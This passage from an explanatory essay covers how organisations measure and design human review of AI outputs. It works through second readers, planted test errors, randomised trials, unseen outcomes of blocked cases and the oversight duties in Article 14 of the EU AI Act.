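With these rates, requiring both readers to agree works best when fewer than about 27% of outputs are wrong, and letting either reader act works best when more are. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026), a simulation of checks on American food benefits, assumes that 80% of the cases flagged by AI contain real errors. In 1,000 such cases, two readers would remove 634 errors if either could act, and 286 if they had to agree. The simulation included no further review of flagged cases,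 so any error the first reader failed to correct remained. A second review of the flagged cases that the first reader left unchanged would be worth considering.

All this depends on the readers making different mistakes. If the correlation between their misses is 0.5, two readers who may each act catch 72% of wrong outputs, compared with 84% if their misses are independent. If the second reader always repeats the first's decisions, she adds working hours but catches no more errors. Two people with the same training who read the same file and see the same score will often make the same mistakes, as two probation workers would have with OxRec's faulty formula.

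A second reader is most useful when she has something different to work with. At the car company, one buyer could study the photographs while the other phones the seller, and neither should see the other's opinion before giving their own. Different AI models can also serve as readers. *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (2026) planted 100 errors in psychology papers and found that language models differed surprisingly in which ones they caught. Pooling their findings therefore helped, though all the models might still miss some kinds of error.

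### Measuring correction and spoiling

Everything so far depends on d and f, and most organisations don't know either value. The override rate is easy to calculate, but it can mislead. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* points out that someone who never overrides a machine with a known error rate is not reviewing it, but an override rate equal to the error rate doesn't show that the review works. In the difficult batch, 20% of the 1,000 outputs were wrong and the reviewer overrode exactly 20%, yet two-fifths of her overrides were mistakes (120 corrected an error and 80 spoiled a correct output).

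Planting known errors in the queue gives a direct estimate of d. According to *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026), American medical laboratories must similarly test samples with known but undisclosed results alongside real patients' samples or face sanctions. The car company could take old purchases whose resale prices it knows, raise some of the offers by 10%, and mix them with the week's real cases. It also needs to include old cases with unchanged offers to estimate f, because planted errors can't be used to measure it. The software must keep any planted offer from reaching a seller.

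Two studies of AI systems that check scientific papers suggest how to plant errors in a test. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) used a clean copy of each paper to measure false alarms, and spread subtle, clear and blatant errors thinly over three other copies. Errors are thinly spread in real papers and real queues too. The first planted errors in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* were so basic that the AI models found them all. The study then made harder ones, partly by deleting text, because people and machines notice a false statement more easily than a missing one. For the car company, a missing accident record would therefore be a better test than an absurd mileage.

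The company needs a fair number of test cases to estimate d and f. With 100 planted errors and a measured d of 60%, the 95% confidence interval for d runs from about 50% to 70%. With 300 untouched cases and a measured f of 10%, the interval for f runs from about 7% to 13%. The break-even share could then range from about 9% to 21%. At ten planted errors a week, the test takes ten weeks. Telling the buyers that the queue contains test cases, without saying which they are, is fairest and may also keep them alert.

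A randomised trial tests the whole checkpoint, including how it handles faults that nobody thought to plant. The clinic could send half of its uncertain predictions, chosen at random, to the receptionist and let the rest stand. Suppose that, after training, she corrects 60% of wrong predictions (d) and wrongly changes 10% of correct ones (f). The share of wrong predictions should then be 16% in the half she reviews, compared with 20% in the other half. The clinic would need about 1,450 predictions in each half to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference.

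In a more efficient trial, she would review every uncertain prediction and the clinic would ignore a random half of her overrides, much as the car-parts retailer did with its merchants. Among the predictions she wants to change, the model's answer is wrong 60% of the time and hers is wrong 40% of the time. The clinic can detect a gap that large with about 100 overrides in each group, which requires about 1,000 reviewed predictions in all. It should exempt overrides based on a decisive fact, such as a patient being in another hospital.

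When the stakes are high, withholding human review may be unethical or illegal. An organisation can still randomly assign cases to two versions of the checkpoint, such as six or 12 minutes of review, or one or two reviewers. This shows which version works better, but not whether either works better than the model alone.

### Cases whose outcome nobody sees

Suppose the company's buyers review 1,000 purchases that sellers have already agreed to and cancel 100 of them. Of the 900 cars the company buys, 90 lose money. The company will never resell the other 100, so it can't tell whether the buyers were right to cancel. If all 100 would have lost money, the checkpoint reduced the share of bad purchases from 19% to 10%. If none would have, the company missed out on 100 good purchases. A manager who looks only at completed purchases won't see any wrong cancellations.

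Fraud screening has the same difficulty with blocked payments. *When Can Fraud Operations Authorize Automation?* also had to leave out transactions of unknown status from one of its data sets, and acknowledges that the results apply only to the rest. A company that leaves out its cancelled purchases should likewise limit its conclusions to the purchases that remain. If it later retrains the model only on cars that passed review, the model will learn nothing from the purchases the buyers stopped.

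The surest way to learn whether cases were rightly blocked is to let a few of them, chosen at random, go ahead. If the company completes 20 of the 100 cancelled purchases and eight lose money, the buyers were right to cancel about 40% of the time. With so few cars, the true figure could be anywhere from about 20% to 60%, but even that range rules out the possibility that the buyers were nearly always right. Nobody should run this test on a defendant whom a judge considers dangerous or a payment that looks like theft from a pensioner.

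Sometimes the outcome of a blocked case can be found elsewhere. The company could look for the cancelled cars in other dealers' advertisements, although an asking price is not a sale price. If cases are assigned to reviewers at random, researchers can compare strict reviewers with lenient ones, as they did with bail judges. A panel could also judge the blocked cases afterwards without knowing what the reviewer decided, but its verdict would still be an opinion. If none of these is possible, the organisation should report the best and worst cases, as above, rather than assume that every block was right.

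### When to widen, change or remove the checkpoint

Adding a checkpoint after a failure is easier than removing it later, because the manager who removes it will be blamed for the next bad decision. The board can make removal easier by agreeing on the rules for it before the test results arrive.

| Result after three months | Action |
|---|---|
| A clear gain, and many errors among cases that just missed selection | Review more cases |
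| Many planted errors missed, but few when reviewers have more time | Give them more time and fewer cases |
| Many right outputs spoiled, mostly through differences of opinion | Allow overrides only for new facts, or require a second reader to agree |
| A clear loss | Stop reviewing these cases before they take effect, but keep the random sample and the data alarm |
| No clear gain or loss | Continue to a fixed date, then stop unless the gain is worth the hours |

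The first row needs the random sample, because without it nobody knows how many errors remain among the unselected cases.

If the company tries five selection rules and keeps the one with the best results, part of that rule's success will be luck. Chatrath and colleagues avoided this by choosing their cut-offs on 375 cases and testing them, unchanged, on the other 375. A system passed only if the lower end of its confidence interval reached the target, so a good average was not enough. They did not allow a system that failed to try again on the same test cases.

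The result can also go out of date. If only wages or the cost of an error change, the company can recalculate the break-even point from its existing figures. If it retrains the model, p may change, and d and f may change too because the remaining errors may be harder to spot. If it brings in new staff or a new display, it needs to measure d and f again. Reviewers can also lose their skill when the model does most of the work, so *Builder, Defender, Breaker* recommends regular practice without the model and tests of their unaided performance on planted faults.

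### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

Some organisations will have to provide human oversight whatever their tests show. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act applies to high-risk systems, which include those used in recruitment, credit scoring and law enforcement. A used-car pricing model is not on the list. Providers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. As *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026) summarises it, the people in charge must be able to:

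- understand what the system can and can't do;
- stay alert to automation bias;
- interpret the output correctly;
- disregard or override the output;
- stop the system.

Article 26 requires the organisation using the system to assign oversight to competent, trained staff with enough authority. Under the Commission's draft guidelines, adding a person who can't overturn a system's output doesn't take the system out of the high-risk class.

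These duties do not apply yet. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) explains that an amending regulation, in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. In general, a system already on the market by the relevant date comes under the rules only if its design changes significantly afterwards, though public authorities face a separate deadline. National Law Review's *EU AI Act Readiness* notes that the delay did not change the obligations themselves.

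Article 14 doesn't specify how many errors a reviewer must catch, how many she may add, or how long she must spend on each case. *Human Oversight of Artificial Intelligence* (Salgado-Criado, 2025) observes that the Act leaves organisations to choose their own acceptable ranges. This flexibility is reasonable, since the right figures for a hospital would be wrong for a bank, but it makes the duty hard to enforce. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) argues that a regulator would struggle to prove that automation bias had occurred, partly because nobody may know what the right decision was. Another difficulty is that the provider must make reviewers aware of the bias, while the employer controls many of its causes, such as time pressure.

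*On the Complexities of Testing for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements* (2025) predicts that compliance tests will range from checklists to experiments on whether oversight works. Checklists are cheaper, and many organisations lack the skills to run experiments. But a checklist can't show whether a reviewer is good at the job. A reviewer could have the training, the authority and the stop button that the Act calls for, and still correct only 10% of wrong outputs while spoiling 10% of right ones. That reviewer would add more errors than they removed if fewer than half of the system's outputs were wrong.
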